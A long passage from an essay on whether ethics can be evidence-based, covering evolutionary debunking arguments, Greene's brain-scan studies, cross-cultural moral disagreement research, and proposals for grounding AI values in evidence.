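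Realists can also say that moral knowledge is a by-product of more general evolved abilities, like astrophysics, which people can do even though their ancestors never needed it. Street thinks that an ability to detect independent moral truths would have to be highly specialised, and that it is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen by accident. A realist could reply that moral knowledge takes only ordinary reasoning, not a specialised ability. But that reasoning needs premises, and natural selection influenced the moral ones.

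Pain may be the realist's best example, and Harris's argument about the worst possible misery depends on something like it. Street asks what makes a sensation a pain. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they still feel the sensation but no longer mind it. If the sensation alone counts as pain, it is hard to see why it would be bad for a patient who had come to enjoy it. If it counts as pain only if the person is averse to it, its badness depends partly on an evaluative attitude. A realist could accept this and still say that having a sensation one hates is bad, whatever anyone thinks about it, but Street would then ask how we know that.

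Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes. On her view, breaking a leg is bad because we take it to be bad and still do after examining that attitude in light of our others. Since natural selection helped form the attitudes on which value depends, it would be unsurprising if the judgements it favoured tended to match what is valuable. A person's moral judgements would then be evidence, but only of what that person values on reflection. Street adds that other powerful causes of our values could raise the same problem for realists. The training that gives an AI system its values might also raise it.

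### Greene's experiments

Street's argument casts doubt on all value judgements equally if realism is true. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, has tried to discredit some moral judgements and keep others.

In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of two successive groups of nine people while each person considered up to about sixty dilemmas. A later study added 32 people. Some dilemmas weren't moral, such as which way to turn a turnip harvester. The researchers called a moral dilemma personal if the person deciding would cause serious bodily harm to someone in particular, other than by redirecting an existing threat. Pushing the man off the footbridge is personal in this sense, but steering the trolley isn't.

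Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain regions associated with emotion, and impersonal ones in regions associated with reasoning and working memory. People took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of a personal harm and 5.0 seconds to disapprove. Greene concluded that we recoil from pushing the man because of a fast emotional process, and that we count the lives through a slower one. He attributes typically deontological judgements to emotion and typically consequentialist ones to reasoning.

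The difference in response times depended on cases that nearly everyone quickly rejected. Berker points out that one of the personal dilemmas was whether to push a nasty boss off a building to be rid of him. The quick answers to such cases lowered the average time for disapproval, and when Greene's team left them out, they found no reliable difference. Two other researchers asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas, and most thought only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas set a deontological option against a consequentialist one.

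Quinlan and Cohen (2025) add in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that the 2001 scans compared brain activity across kinds of dilemma, not between people who gave different answers to the same dilemma. Most of the brain regions involved have several functions, so activity in one of them doesn't reveal how a person reached a judgement. Greene has objected that Berker misunderstood his methods and overlooked much of his best evidence.

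Experiments that change how people think are a more direct test. If Greene is right, people should give more consequentialist answers when they have time to reflect and fewer when they are hurried or distracted. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 such studies with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted, but it was tiny (0.06 of a standard deviation) and not statistically significant. It fell to about zero when Rehren corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In studies that had checked that their method changed how people were thinking, the effect was still small, at 0.11.

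In one of the largest experiments in that pool, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people gave utilitarian answers in 48.6% of dilemmas under time pressure and 45.3% when they had to wait. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022), 119 Japanese students judged the standard trolley dilemma. Utilitarian judgements fell from 52.9% when they answered intuitively to 43.7% when they deliberated, and to 37.0% after a group discussion. A newer experiment, *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, found that distraction made people more likely to choose the utilitarian option when that option required them to act. These results give little support to the idea that reflection turns people into consequentialists, though emotion may well affect moral judgement.

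### The premise that no scan can supply

Berker argues that even if Greene's psychology had held up, it wouldn't show which judgements to trust. Emotions might be a good way to notice what matters morally. They might also work as rough shortcuts, but we couldn't know that the shortcuts lead us astray without already knowing the right answers. And evolution presumably shaped consequentialist judgements as well as deontological ones.

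Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have a better argument. They say that our reaction to the footbridge case depends on whether we would kill the man at close quarters, which makes no moral difference. Singer asks why it should matter that a killer used a method available a million years ago rather than one invented in the last two hundred years. Both admit that they are assuming a moral premise about what matters, which they didn't get from an experiment. Berker replies that this premise makes the brain scans unnecessary, because if a judgement depends on something morally irrelevant, we should distrust it whichever part of the brain produced it.

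He agrees that physical closeness is irrelevant, but doubts that deontologists are responding to it. In a case invented by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of the trolley. Someone can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will then crush a bystander. This is a personal harm by Greene's definition, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. So something subtler than closeness makes the footbridge case seem different, and it might matter morally. Deontologists can also accuse consequentialists of ignoring something relevant, such as the fact that one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss.

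Berker is right about where the moral premise comes from, but once people accept it, experiments can still give them important reasons to reconsider their judgements. Suppose a magistrate learns from a study of her own decisions that she gives longer sentences just before lunch. She already believed that her hunger was irrelevant to what an offender deserves, so the study gives her a good reason to reconsider some of her sentences. She could learn about this pattern from court records, without a brain scan.

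Greene later argued in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2015) that understanding moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. Dale explains in *Neurons and normativity* (2020) that Greene thinks we should trust conscious reasoning over automatic emotion when a problem is unfamiliar. Dale criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, and it does seem hard to apply. For example, most of us are familiar with pushing people but not with runaway trolleys, so it is unclear whether pushing someone in front of one counts as an unfamiliar problem.

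The philosopher Stephen Butterfill rebuilds the argument in *Greene contra Ethics*, part of his lecture notes. His version keeps the distinction between fast and slow processes and the premise that fast ones are unreliable in unfamiliar situations. It doesn't depend on the claim that reflection favours consequentialism, so Rehren's results weaken it less. In the *Conclusion* to that part of his course, Butterfill infers that we can't gain moral knowledge from unargued judgements about particular scenarios or from debatable principles. That would rule out reflective equilibrium as a route to moral knowledge, but it wouldn't establish consequentialism, which also rests on a debatable principle.

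### When a judgement is good evidence

A moral judgement is better evidence if people reach it independently, just as a hundred witnesses who all read the same newspaper are little better than one. Curry and his colleagues found that people all over the world approve of cooperation, but if selection gave everyone the same tendencies, they would agree whether or not the judgement was true. Agreement is stronger evidence when people start from different beliefs or have something to lose by agreeing. John Newton's eventual horror at the slave trade is some evidence for this reason, since he had once captained slave ships.

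It also matters whether a judgement stays the same when only the wording or the person's mood changes. In an experiment that Berker mentions, people who had just watched a funny clip from *Saturday Night Live* were more likely to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge than people who had watched a dull documentary. The clip gave them no reason to approve. The Japanese students may have had a reason, since someone may have made a good point in their discussion. A judgement can count as evidence even if some arguments would change it, but it should not change just because someone is in a better mood. Even a stable judgement may be wrong, as the settled opinions of many slave owners were.

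The hardest requirement to meet is that we know how a judgement is linked to what it is about. Suppose a mother judges that a smack frightened her son. Another adult in the room can reach the same judgement independently, and the mother may still think so the next morning. We also know roughly how a child's fear shows in his face and how parents learn to read it. Her judgement that it was wrong to frighten him may be just as independent and stable, but to explain its link to wrongness we need to know what wrongness is. If wrongness consists in harm to human needs, her sympathy for her son may provide the link. If it depends on her own values, as Street thinks, the link is her reflection on those values. Non-naturalists need another link, which the comparison with mathematics doesn't yet provide.

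## Whether better evidence would end moral disagreement

People's moral judgements often contradict each other, so they can't all be right. Doctors disagree too, but they expect better evidence to settle most of their disputes in time. If better evidence would also settle moral disputes, ethics would look much more like a science. But if people who agreed on all the facts would still disagree about what is right, a science of ethics would need some other way to decide between their views.

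### Mackie's argument

The error theorist J. L. Mackie based one of his arguments against objective values on the way moral codes vary between societies, periods and classes. He accepted that variation alone proves nothing, because scientists also disagree about questions that have a true answer. But scientists disagree when they have too little evidence to choose between hypotheses, whereas moral disagreements seemed to him to follow from different ways of life. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He thought this explained the variation better than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values but most people perceive them badly.

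The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out a gap in this argument. People who live monogamously might approve of monogamy whether or not it was right, so Mackie's explanation is compatible with moral facts. Disagreement counts against moral facts only if such facts would make disagreement unlikely. The philosopher David Wiggins proposed a premise that would close the gap: in favourable circumstances, people will come to agree on what is true.

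Realists usually reply that circumstances have seldom been favourable. Many people who disagree about the death penalty also disagree about whether it deters murder. Slave owners had an obvious interest in believing that slavery was permissible. Some disagreements are only apparent. For example, a society that lets parents abandon a newborn in a famine may share our principle that killing is permissible only in extreme circumstances. Boyd even claimed that "agreement on nonmoral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement" about everyday moral questions.

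Researchers could test Boyd's claim by looking for people who disagree about a case even though they accept the same facts about it, have nothing to gain from either answer, and are thinking clearly. If many such disagreements persist, facts alone won't end them. Most arguments about smacking don't qualify, because the two sides interpret the research differently. Two councillors who know exactly how the lorries will affect Ann, Bill and Carla but still disagree about the route would qualify if they were real.

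### Forty million decisions about a car

The largest attempt to compare moral judgements across countries was an online game. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed players a driverless car that was about to crash and asked which of two groups it should spare. In one scenario, the car's brakes have failed, and it can either go straight on and kill three elderly people crossing against the lights, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The game varied nine features, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. More than two million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

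Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. With the other features averaged out, a young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. Nearly half a million players also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these factors reversed any of the preferences.

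Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also strongly favoured women and fit people, and cared less than others about putting humans before pets.

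The game meets the test fairly well, because players knew for certain who would die in each case and the characters were strangers to them. But the players' circumstances differed. Those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, presumably because they were used to seeing people break such rules. Players from countries with more economic inequality distinguished more sharply between rich and poor characters. A realist can call the first pattern a sensible response to local conditions and the second a prejudice. Mackie could say that both reflect people's ways of life, and the data don't show who is right.

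The sample is also less representative than its size suggests, since the players chose themselves and needed an internet connection. They had to pick one of two outcomes, so someone who thought a car should ignore age could act on this only by following another rule, such as always going straight. In 2017, a German ethics commission said that cars must not distinguish between people by age. Its disagreement with the players doesn't seem to be over any fact about children or crashes.

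### Villagers, students and a magistrate

Simpler dilemmas give mixed results. A 2007 internet study, included in a list of earlier research by Curry and colleagues, gave trolley problems to people in Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain. It compared killing someone as a necessary means of saving others with killing someone as a side effect, and found no significant difference between the four populations. This is weak evidence of universal agreement, because these countries share a language and much of their history.

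Researchers who studied more distant societies found larger differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes a study of rural Mayans in Chiapas, Mexico, who judged causing a harm no worse than allowing the same harm. Mayans in a nearby town and Western internet users thought causing it was substantially worse. A 2016 study of eight traditional small-scale societies and two Western ones examined how much it mattered to people whether someone had meant to do wrong. Intention mattered a great deal in some societies, including both Western ones, and little or not at all in others. These findings make it harder to build an ethical theory on shared intuitions, since many philosophers treat intention and the difference between causing and allowing harm as basic.

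The philosopher Richard Brandt had looked for disagreements of this kind among the Hopi of the American Southwest, whom he studied for a book published in 1954. Hopi children sometimes tied a bird to a string and played with it so roughly that it died, and one man told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt checked whether the Hopi thought that birds felt no pain, or that a bird that died this way would be rewarded in an afterlife. They believed neither, so he concluded that they and white Americans had different attitudes. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that practices take their meaning from a whole culture, and that outsiders can't be sure both sides are judging the same thing. But if she is right, realists can't use anthropology to show moral agreement either.

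In another study, Chinese students and American students of European descent considered a version of the judge-and-mob case, in which the authorities frame an innocent man for murder to prevent a riot. The Americans tended to say that this was wrong, and the Chinese tended to say that it was right. The two groups did not differ significantly in their answers about whether the man would suffer or whether riots would cause suffering.

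This is close to what the test requires, although the data were unpublished and two groups of students can't represent two civilisations. The students may also have disagreed about things they weren't asked about, such as how far to trust officials who frame people. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, notes that the Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests that they thought he had been wronged. Fitzpatrick thinks both groups valued individual liberty and social harmony but disagreed about how to weigh them against each other.

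Fitzpatrick also argues that studies of this kind mostly record quick intuitions. Few participants had tried to fit their principles and judgements together, so their answers don't show what they would think after careful reflection. This is a reasonable caution, but it also applies to the agreement that researchers find, such as the worldwide preference for saving more lives.

### Honour in the American South

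John Doris and Alexandra Plakias think psychologists have found a lasting disagreement between white Americans in the North and the South about how a man should respond to an insult. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen traced it to the herders from remote parts of Britain who settled much of the South. Herds are far easier to steal than land, and where there was no effective law, a herder protected his animals by having a reputation for hitting back. Herding has almost disappeared from the South, and the region now has police, but Nisbett and Cohen argue that this culture of honour has survived.

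In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence in response to various affronts "extremely justified". Nisbett and Cohen's team also wrote to hundreds of employers, posing as a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan with one conviction. In some letters he had stolen a car when his family needed money, and in others he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In the 112 replies the researchers analysed, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the car thief. One southern employer told the killer that anyone could have been in his situation, and invited him to drop in if he was ever nearby.

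In a laboratory experiment, the team recruited white male students at the University of Michigan. An actor bumped into some of them in a corridor and called each one an "asshole". Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85% in the insulted southerners and about 35% in the insulted northerners. Testosterone rose by about 14% in the southerners and 5% in the northerners. Among students who were not insulted, the two groups hardly differed.

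Doris and Plakias argue that none of the usual explanations explains away this disagreement. The employers had nothing to gain by forgiving a stranger from Michigan. Northerners and southerners agree about what counts as an insult, and there is no sign that either group reasons badly. Southerners might change their minds if they saw vividly how many deaths the code of honour causes, but some might answer that honour is worth those deaths.

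The evidence for a regional difference is good, but it is less clear that the difference is about right and wrong. The 112 replies were split between two regions and two kinds of letter, an average of 28 for each combination. An employer can also pity a man who killed in a fight without thinking he was right to fight. Critics of Doris and Plakias similarly argue that the southerners may only be more forgiving, or condemn the violence less strongly. The hormone results are even weaker evidence of a moral difference, since a man can be furious and still think it wrong to throw a punch. The surveys are the best evidence here, because respondents judged what was justified.

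Dan Demetriou, a philosopher who criticises Nisbett and Cohen's account of where honour comes from, thinks the disagreement is real and deep. In *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014), he describes honour as a system of rules for competing for prestige. He concludes that there may be several sound moral principles, some of which suit certain contexts better than others. A realist can accept this, but would then need to know which principle applies in a particular case, such as when one man insults another in a bar.

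### The same values in a different order

People agree much more about what is valuable than about what matters most. One study listed by Curry and colleagues asked teachers and students in 20 countries to rate 56 values. Benevolence, conformity, tradition and concern for everyone's welfare were nearly universal. But people in communal societies gave more weight to tradition, conformity and benevolence, and people in more contractual societies to independence and universal concern. Another study compared about 2,000 people in Asia with more than 100,000 in the West on the five moral foundations and found minuscule differences, the largest being 0.08 of a standard deviation, for group loyalty.

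Small differences can still lead to opposite decisions. Suppose Mary and Ruth are clerks in different housing offices, and each has one empty flat to assign. In both offices, the family at the top of the list has waited three years, and the clerk's brother, who has two small children, has waited two. On a scale from 1 to 7, Mary rates loyalty to family at 6 and fairness at 5, while Ruth rates loyalty at 5 and fairness at 6. Mary gives her flat to her brother, and Ruth gives hers to the family that has waited longer.

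Evidence might change Mary's mind. She may not know how quickly people stop trusting a housing office that favours relatives, or how badly the other family is living. But she could learn all this and still think a sister who won't bend a rule for her brother is a poor sister. Ruth could also learn how much her brother's children will suffer and still refuse to bend the rule.

Sometimes people rank values differently because they live in different conditions. In a study of 168 societies, people considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate in 90 and a moral duty in 38. A family that can't call the police may need a reputation for revenge, as the herders did, and might give up vengeance if it could rely on a court. If it did give up vengeance, the original disagreement would have been about what works without courts.

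Most moral disagreement also lies within countries rather than between them. In a reanalysis of surveys from about 90 countries, a person's country explained only 9% of the variation in judgements about matters such as lying, and 22% for matters such as homosexuality. Mackie did mention differences between classes and groups in the same society. Still, research into why moral disagreement persists should perhaps focus less on differences between countries and more on those within them.

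### What philosophers do with the same information

Fitzpatrick's objection, that most people have reflected too little, applies least to philosophers, who have read many of the same books and know the arguments for each other's views. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports on two surveys of the profession. The first, in 2009, asked 931 philosophers 30 questions. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world 100 questions. Respondents divided between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, with no majority for any. Most favoured moral realism, but a substantial minority rejected it.

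Ignorance of what happens to the man on the footbridge cannot explain these divisions. The philosopher Brian Leiter therefore considers the history of disagreement among philosophers the clearest challenge to realism. But philosophers may disagree more about theories than about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work from 2025 indicating that clear majorities of ethicists agree in several debates about practical issues. Similarly, physicists agree about the results of experiments while they argue over what quantum mechanics implies about the world. This comparison is too favorable to ethics, though, because the physicists' interpretations all have to fit the same precise measurements.

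This sort of disagreement might threaten moral knowledge even if there are moral truths. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. On her view, many people don't know whether eating meat is wrong, even if they happen to be right. Her principle doesn't threaten beliefs that nearly everyone accepts, such as that pain is bad, but a science of ethics would be least useful for those beliefs.

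### Reasons to expect people to converge

Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that it was too early to despair of agreement, because people had pursued ethics without religion for only a short time. In *On What Matters* he tried to show that the main theories were already closer than their supporters thought. He revised Kant's idea to say that everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everybody to accept. He then argued that these are the principles that would make things go best if everybody accepted them, which some consequentialists already believe we should follow. He also argued that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, so Scanlon's theory would recommend them too. Parfit compared the theories' supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

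Even if this argument works, it doesn't cover a consequentialist who judges each act separately and would push the man off the footbridge. Many Kantians would also deny that Carla could rationally will a principle that sends every lorry down her street. People who accepted the whole formula could still disagree about whether things go best when total well-being is highest or when the worst-off person does better. Parfit reached his conclusion by argument, so it doesn't show that empirical evidence would lead people to agree.

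Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives new knowledge a larger role. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), he proposes that instead of asking whether there are moral facts, we ask how far people's values converge as they adopt better concepts for understanding the world, as doctors did when they replaced curses with bacteria. Such changes can affect values because someone who values a thing that turns out not to exist has to decide what to value instead. If people with very different values end up with similar ones, that is closer to realism, and if people with similar values drift apart, that is closer to anti-realism.

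Ngo gives one example of people's values converging and one of them diverging. In the first, an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure and a utilitarian who cares about everyone's both accept Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. The utilitarian changes little, but Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist will start to care about people who are partly him, which brings his values closer to the utilitarian's. In the second, two people who oppose coercion come to think of the mind as a collection of parts with different aims. One decides that using guilt to force oneself to work is also coercion and tries to stop. The other still objects only to coercing other people.

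Ngo's question is more useful than a yes-or-no question about realism, because people can investigate it one belief at a time. But his answers depend on what counts as a reasonable response to new knowledge. The egoist might conclude that his future self is only partly him and care about it less, which would not bring his views closer to the utilitarian's. Ngo recognises the difficulty and suggests asking whether standards of reasonableness converge too. If they don't, he accepts that people may respond however they like.

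### Why agreement might not last

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, is more pessimistic. Its question is whether people with good conditions for reflection, including advice from superintelligent AI, would agree on what makes the future good and act on it. Present agreement is poor evidence that they would, because people with very different ideals all want health and wealth, which help with almost any plan. Once people have plenty of both, someone who thinks pleasure is the only good and someone who thinks people should get what they want may recommend very different lives.

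The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whichever way each went. If they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place, as a moral truth might, so it illustrates the pessimistic view without supporting it.

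Forethought's historical argument is stronger. People may have converged on democracy and equal rights because they learned something, or because they gave in to pressure. The Mormon Church, for example, endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Forethought adds that people who grew up with modern values will naturally see a trend towards those values as progress. Many past reforms also came about because the victims organised and protested, and animals such as chickens can't do that.

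The essay also argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct morality may seem so strange to most people that they won't follow it even if they come to believe it. For example, you might buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspect that, after years of reflection, you could no longer justify doing so when strangers needed the money more. If realism is false, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to arrive at exactly the same view.

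However, Forethought's standard is very high. It requires enough agreement to produce a nearly ideal future, so even two utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best. People could fall far short of that and still agree about smacking or about framing an innocent man.

### Whether disagreement counts against moral truth

Some realists defend their view without assuming that moral opinions would converge. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, concludes that disagreement alone has almost no weight against realism. He says the ancient Greeks who thought slavery permissible were simply wrong, and that their mistake doesn't show there was no truth about slavery, any more than any other mistake would. He also thinks it very unlikely that agreement on the facts would end moral disagreement. A Nazi who learned all about the physiology of pain,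 and that it applies equally to Jews and everyone else, wouldn't become a supporter of human rights as a result.

Enoch thinks realists have many other ways to explain why people disagree, and that self-interest is the most powerful. Peter Singer and the philosopher Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. If they are right, most of us are behaving terribly, so we have a strong motive not to believe them. Self-interest can also explain why people disagree more about ethics than about mathematics, since people seldom have much to lose by accepting a theorem. It also helps explain why support for slavery was stronger in the slave-owning South than in the North.

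This explanation works well for disagreements about slavery and famine relief, but less well for the cases that best meet the test. A student in Beijing gains nothing by approving of an imaginary magistrate, nor does a Moral Machine player in Lima by sparing a young pedestrian. Enoch can add that people reason badly, lack imagination, or let their culture distort their judgement. But with so many explanations available, a realist can explain away almost any disagreement. Enoch also accepts that moral facts nobody could discover would be "a very small comfort for the realist". A science of ethics would need moral truths that its practitioners could discover.

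### Findings that should change minds

Researchers could repeat the magistrate case with people in China and the United States, this time asking about everything that might matter, including whether the framing would stay secret and whether courts there are usually honest. They could correct factual mistakes, let participants hear the best arguments on both sides for several weeks, and then ask for private answers. If the two groups still disagreed as much as before, and the same happened with many other cases, Boyd should give up his claim that agreement on facts would end almost all everyday moral disagreement. These results would also be evidence against the view of realists who expect reflection to produce agreement.

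If most of the gap closed, Doris and Plakias should become less confident that such disagreements would survive good conditions. The evidence would be stronger if the two groups moved towards the same answer without ever meeting, since neither could have given in to the other. Researchers would also need to ask again a year later, in case people had agreed only to be polite. Whether or not the gap closed, the result would have little bearing on Enoch's realism, but he should worry about his main explanation if people disagreed just as much when they had nothing at stake. Even complete agreement wouldn't satisfy Street, who would ask whether evolution had given both groups the same tendencies.

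## The case for giving AI an evidence-based ethics

AI systems already answer moral questions, so their developers can't postpone choosing values for them until someone finds out whether Chinese and American students would agree about the magistrate after weeks of discussion. Developers have had to choose without an agreed method. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, trained a model on a short list of written principles that they called a constitution. They acknowledged that they had picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes. Anthropic has since written a new constitution that gives reasons for its principles, but someone who rejects those reasons can still object that a few employees chose them.

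Basing an AI's ethics on evidence seems promising because even a rival company or a suspicious government could check the findings behind the theory. The theory might also show when people are wrong. A chatbot trained to give whatever advice most English parents liked in 1950 would probably have recommended smacking, and its developers would have needed some standard besides parents' approval to call this a mistake.

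Some advocates of an evidence-based ethics for AI want evidence of what people value, some want evidence of which ways of building AI work, and others hope evidence can show what is right. Only the last group needs a science of ethics in the disputed sense. The others can rely on ordinary science, but they need a separate moral premise to turn their findings into a target for AI values.

### Evolved values as a target

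Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, wants to use evidence to establish what people value. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he imagines AI systems that are already well disposed enough to want to learn human values, and that ask us what "human values" means. The best-known answer is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. Dearnaley finds this too loose, since nobody knows whether the reflection would settle on one answer. He would instead direct the systems to evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour by natural selection.

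Dearnaley defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that evolution gave us. They include a liking for flowers, seashores, honesty and temperatures around 75°F. They also include a person's wish to have all the money in every bank vault in town, and the evolved compromises that stop most people from trying to take it. He admits that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that nobody has tested properly. He offers his definition as a starting point for research, most of which he expects AI systems to do.

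He also insists that he isn't a moral realist. When he writes that people should be fair, he usually means that humans, for evolutionary reasons, tend to judge that they should. In an earlier post, *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, he compares another use of "ought" to an engineer saying that a bridge ought to have a certain kind of beam so that it won't collapse. He grants that this leaves out the authority we normally associate with "ought", but says such authority is irrelevant to AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want.

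This avoids the is–ought gap as long as the claim is only that people evolved to value certain things. But a developer who follows Dearnaley also has to accept that AI systems ought to promote those things for everyone. He reasons that a tool, like a beaver's dam, exists for its maker's benefit. That reasoning alone would justify an AI that served only the company that built it. To include everyone else, he appeals to fairness, which social animals extend to members of their group. In a world economy, he says, that group is all of humanity and, to some extent, its dogs and cats.

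A commenter objected that evolved values favour "my tribe" and include a desire for power. Dearnaley answered that this was true on the savannah, but that people who live among nuclear-armed alliances would be wise to treat the whole species as their tribe. This is good advice, but he derives it from the danger of extinction rather than from evolved loyalties, which could equally support an AI that took one country's side.

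### What evolved values leave open

Dearnaley points out that our evolved intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes: they rank some pairs but not others. An AI may need a complete ranking, such as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. He would accept any utility function that agrees with our shared intuitions on every pair they rank.

The town with the lorries shows how much this leaves open. Policy A, which sends every lorry down Carla's street, has the higher total well-being, and policy B, which spreads the lorries out, is better for whoever is worst off. A third policy, C, would leave Ann, Bill and Carla all at 0. Nearly everyone will rank C last, which rules out four of the six possible rankings without ties, but people disagree about whether A or B is better. An AI that maximised the total and one that protected the worst-off person would both pass Dearnaley's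 test, although they would route the lorries differently.

The definition is most useful for ruling out disasters. Dearnaley thinks our intuitions are unequivocal that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, and he infers that it should be very careful about anything irreversible. Our intuitions settle much less about questions such as how to balance individual rights against the cohesion of a group, but he doesn't mind this. Different societies can make different choices, and in his view engineers have "a lot of good design choices left". Somebody still has to make those choices, and evolutionary psychology doesn't provide a way to make them.

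Dearnaley also hopes that evolutionary psychology will provide a theory of errors. A love of sugar and fat helped our ancestors when both were scarce, and now it gives people diabetes. Biologists can explain this mismatch, but they can't say whether it is a mistake. Contraception also reduces the number of children people have, and hardly anyone who uses it thinks it's an error for that reason. Dearnaley accepts that we can't tell from evolutionary theory which desires an AI should respect in these cases, and he falls back on asking what we would want if we knew more. When a commenter said that his proposal continued Yudkowsky's rather than replacing it, he conceded that his title had oversimplified.

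### Whether the machines would count

Dearnaley's most disputed conclusion is that constructed AI should get no moral weight, so its interests shouldn't count for their own sake. He argues that our sense of fairness evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures. They look after themselves and their relatives, and we can't change that, so the best we can do is ally with them. The makers of an AI may be able to do better, by building a machine that cares about people and has no wish to survive for its own sake. Dearnaley compares such a machine to the cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that wants to be eaten.

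He thinks that treating such a machine as a fellow member of society is a category error, and a dangerous one, because people might give rights and power to a system that isn't yet safe. A human mind copied into a computer would count as a member of society, because evolution shaped it. His argument doesn't depend on whether a machine is conscious.

One commenter replied that a sentient being's suffering matters regardless of evolution. The commenter also argued that people could care about AI systems without risking extinction, since they could store a system, switched off, until they knew how to treat it well. Dearnaley did not object to storage if it was secure. He also qualified his view, saying that he is neutral about giving moral weight to weak systems and cautiously in favour of giving it to badly aligned systems of roughly human ability that behave like people.

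The commenter also accused Dearnaley of giving moral advice while pretending not to. He answered that his advice was conditional: if you don't want everyone to die, don't do things that would give a dangerous superintelligence power over us. This is a fair defence, but it supports caution about power and doesn't show that a machine's suffering is unimportant. He also seems to change standards. He defines human values by what people evolved to care about and admits that people naturally extend moral concern to AI, so by his definition that concern may be one of our values. He overrules it because it is maladaptive, although his definition doesn't require values to be adaptive.

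In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that evolutionary debunking arguments raise problems even for how we pose the question of aligning AI. Dearnaley can accept Street's version of the argument because he never claims that evolved values are true. But he can say only that these values are ours if someone asks why machines should keep them now that we know where they came from.

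### Learning ethics as children do

Children acquire ethics with surprisingly little instruction, and *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) suggests that AI systems could do the same. Railton doubts that developers should program in principles, because philosophers disagree about which ones are correct and even an agreed principle takes a lot of understanding to apply. A machine that keeps promises, for instance, has to recognise when changed circumstances mean a promise no longer binds. Railton also doesn't want machines simply to adopt the preferences of the people they meet, because children don't do that either. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures object to an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

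Toddlers in their second year will try to help a stranger who has failed at a task, without encouragement or reward. Railton thinks children learn ethics much as they learn language, by predicting what people will do and adjusting when they are wrong. They have to begin with some trust, because a baby who relied on nobody could never find out who was reliable. He would give AI systems curiosity and the same provisional trust, then let them observe and work with people. A self-driving car might learn in a crowded car park when to push forward and when to give way.

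Polls of his students at the University of Michigan suggest why simple rules might fail. In one case, you can save five workmen from a trolley only by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of it and stop it with his body. In another, you can wave the five to safety, but a bystander will see you too and step into the trolley's path. Between 60% and 70% of the students said you shouldn't beckon, and between 70% and 90% said you should wave. A rule against using someone's body as a means would forbid beckoning but allow waving. But about 80% approved of switching the trolley onto a loop of track where a man's body would stop it, which breaks that rule.

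Most students said they would trust a roommate less for pushing a man off the footbridge, and they answered similarly about beckoning, but not about waving or the loop. Railton suspects they were judging what kind of person would do each thing. He calls the polls only suggestive, since they weren't controlled experiments.

Railton's evidence concerns which experiences make a learner helpful and fair. Psychologists may discover these experiences, but they have to decide first that helpfulness and fairness are the qualities to look for. Railton acknowledges that as infants become more socially sophisticated, they come to prefer familiar people and later members of their own group. A machine that learned the way infants do might acquire the same bias, and its developers would need a moral standard to see this as a fault.

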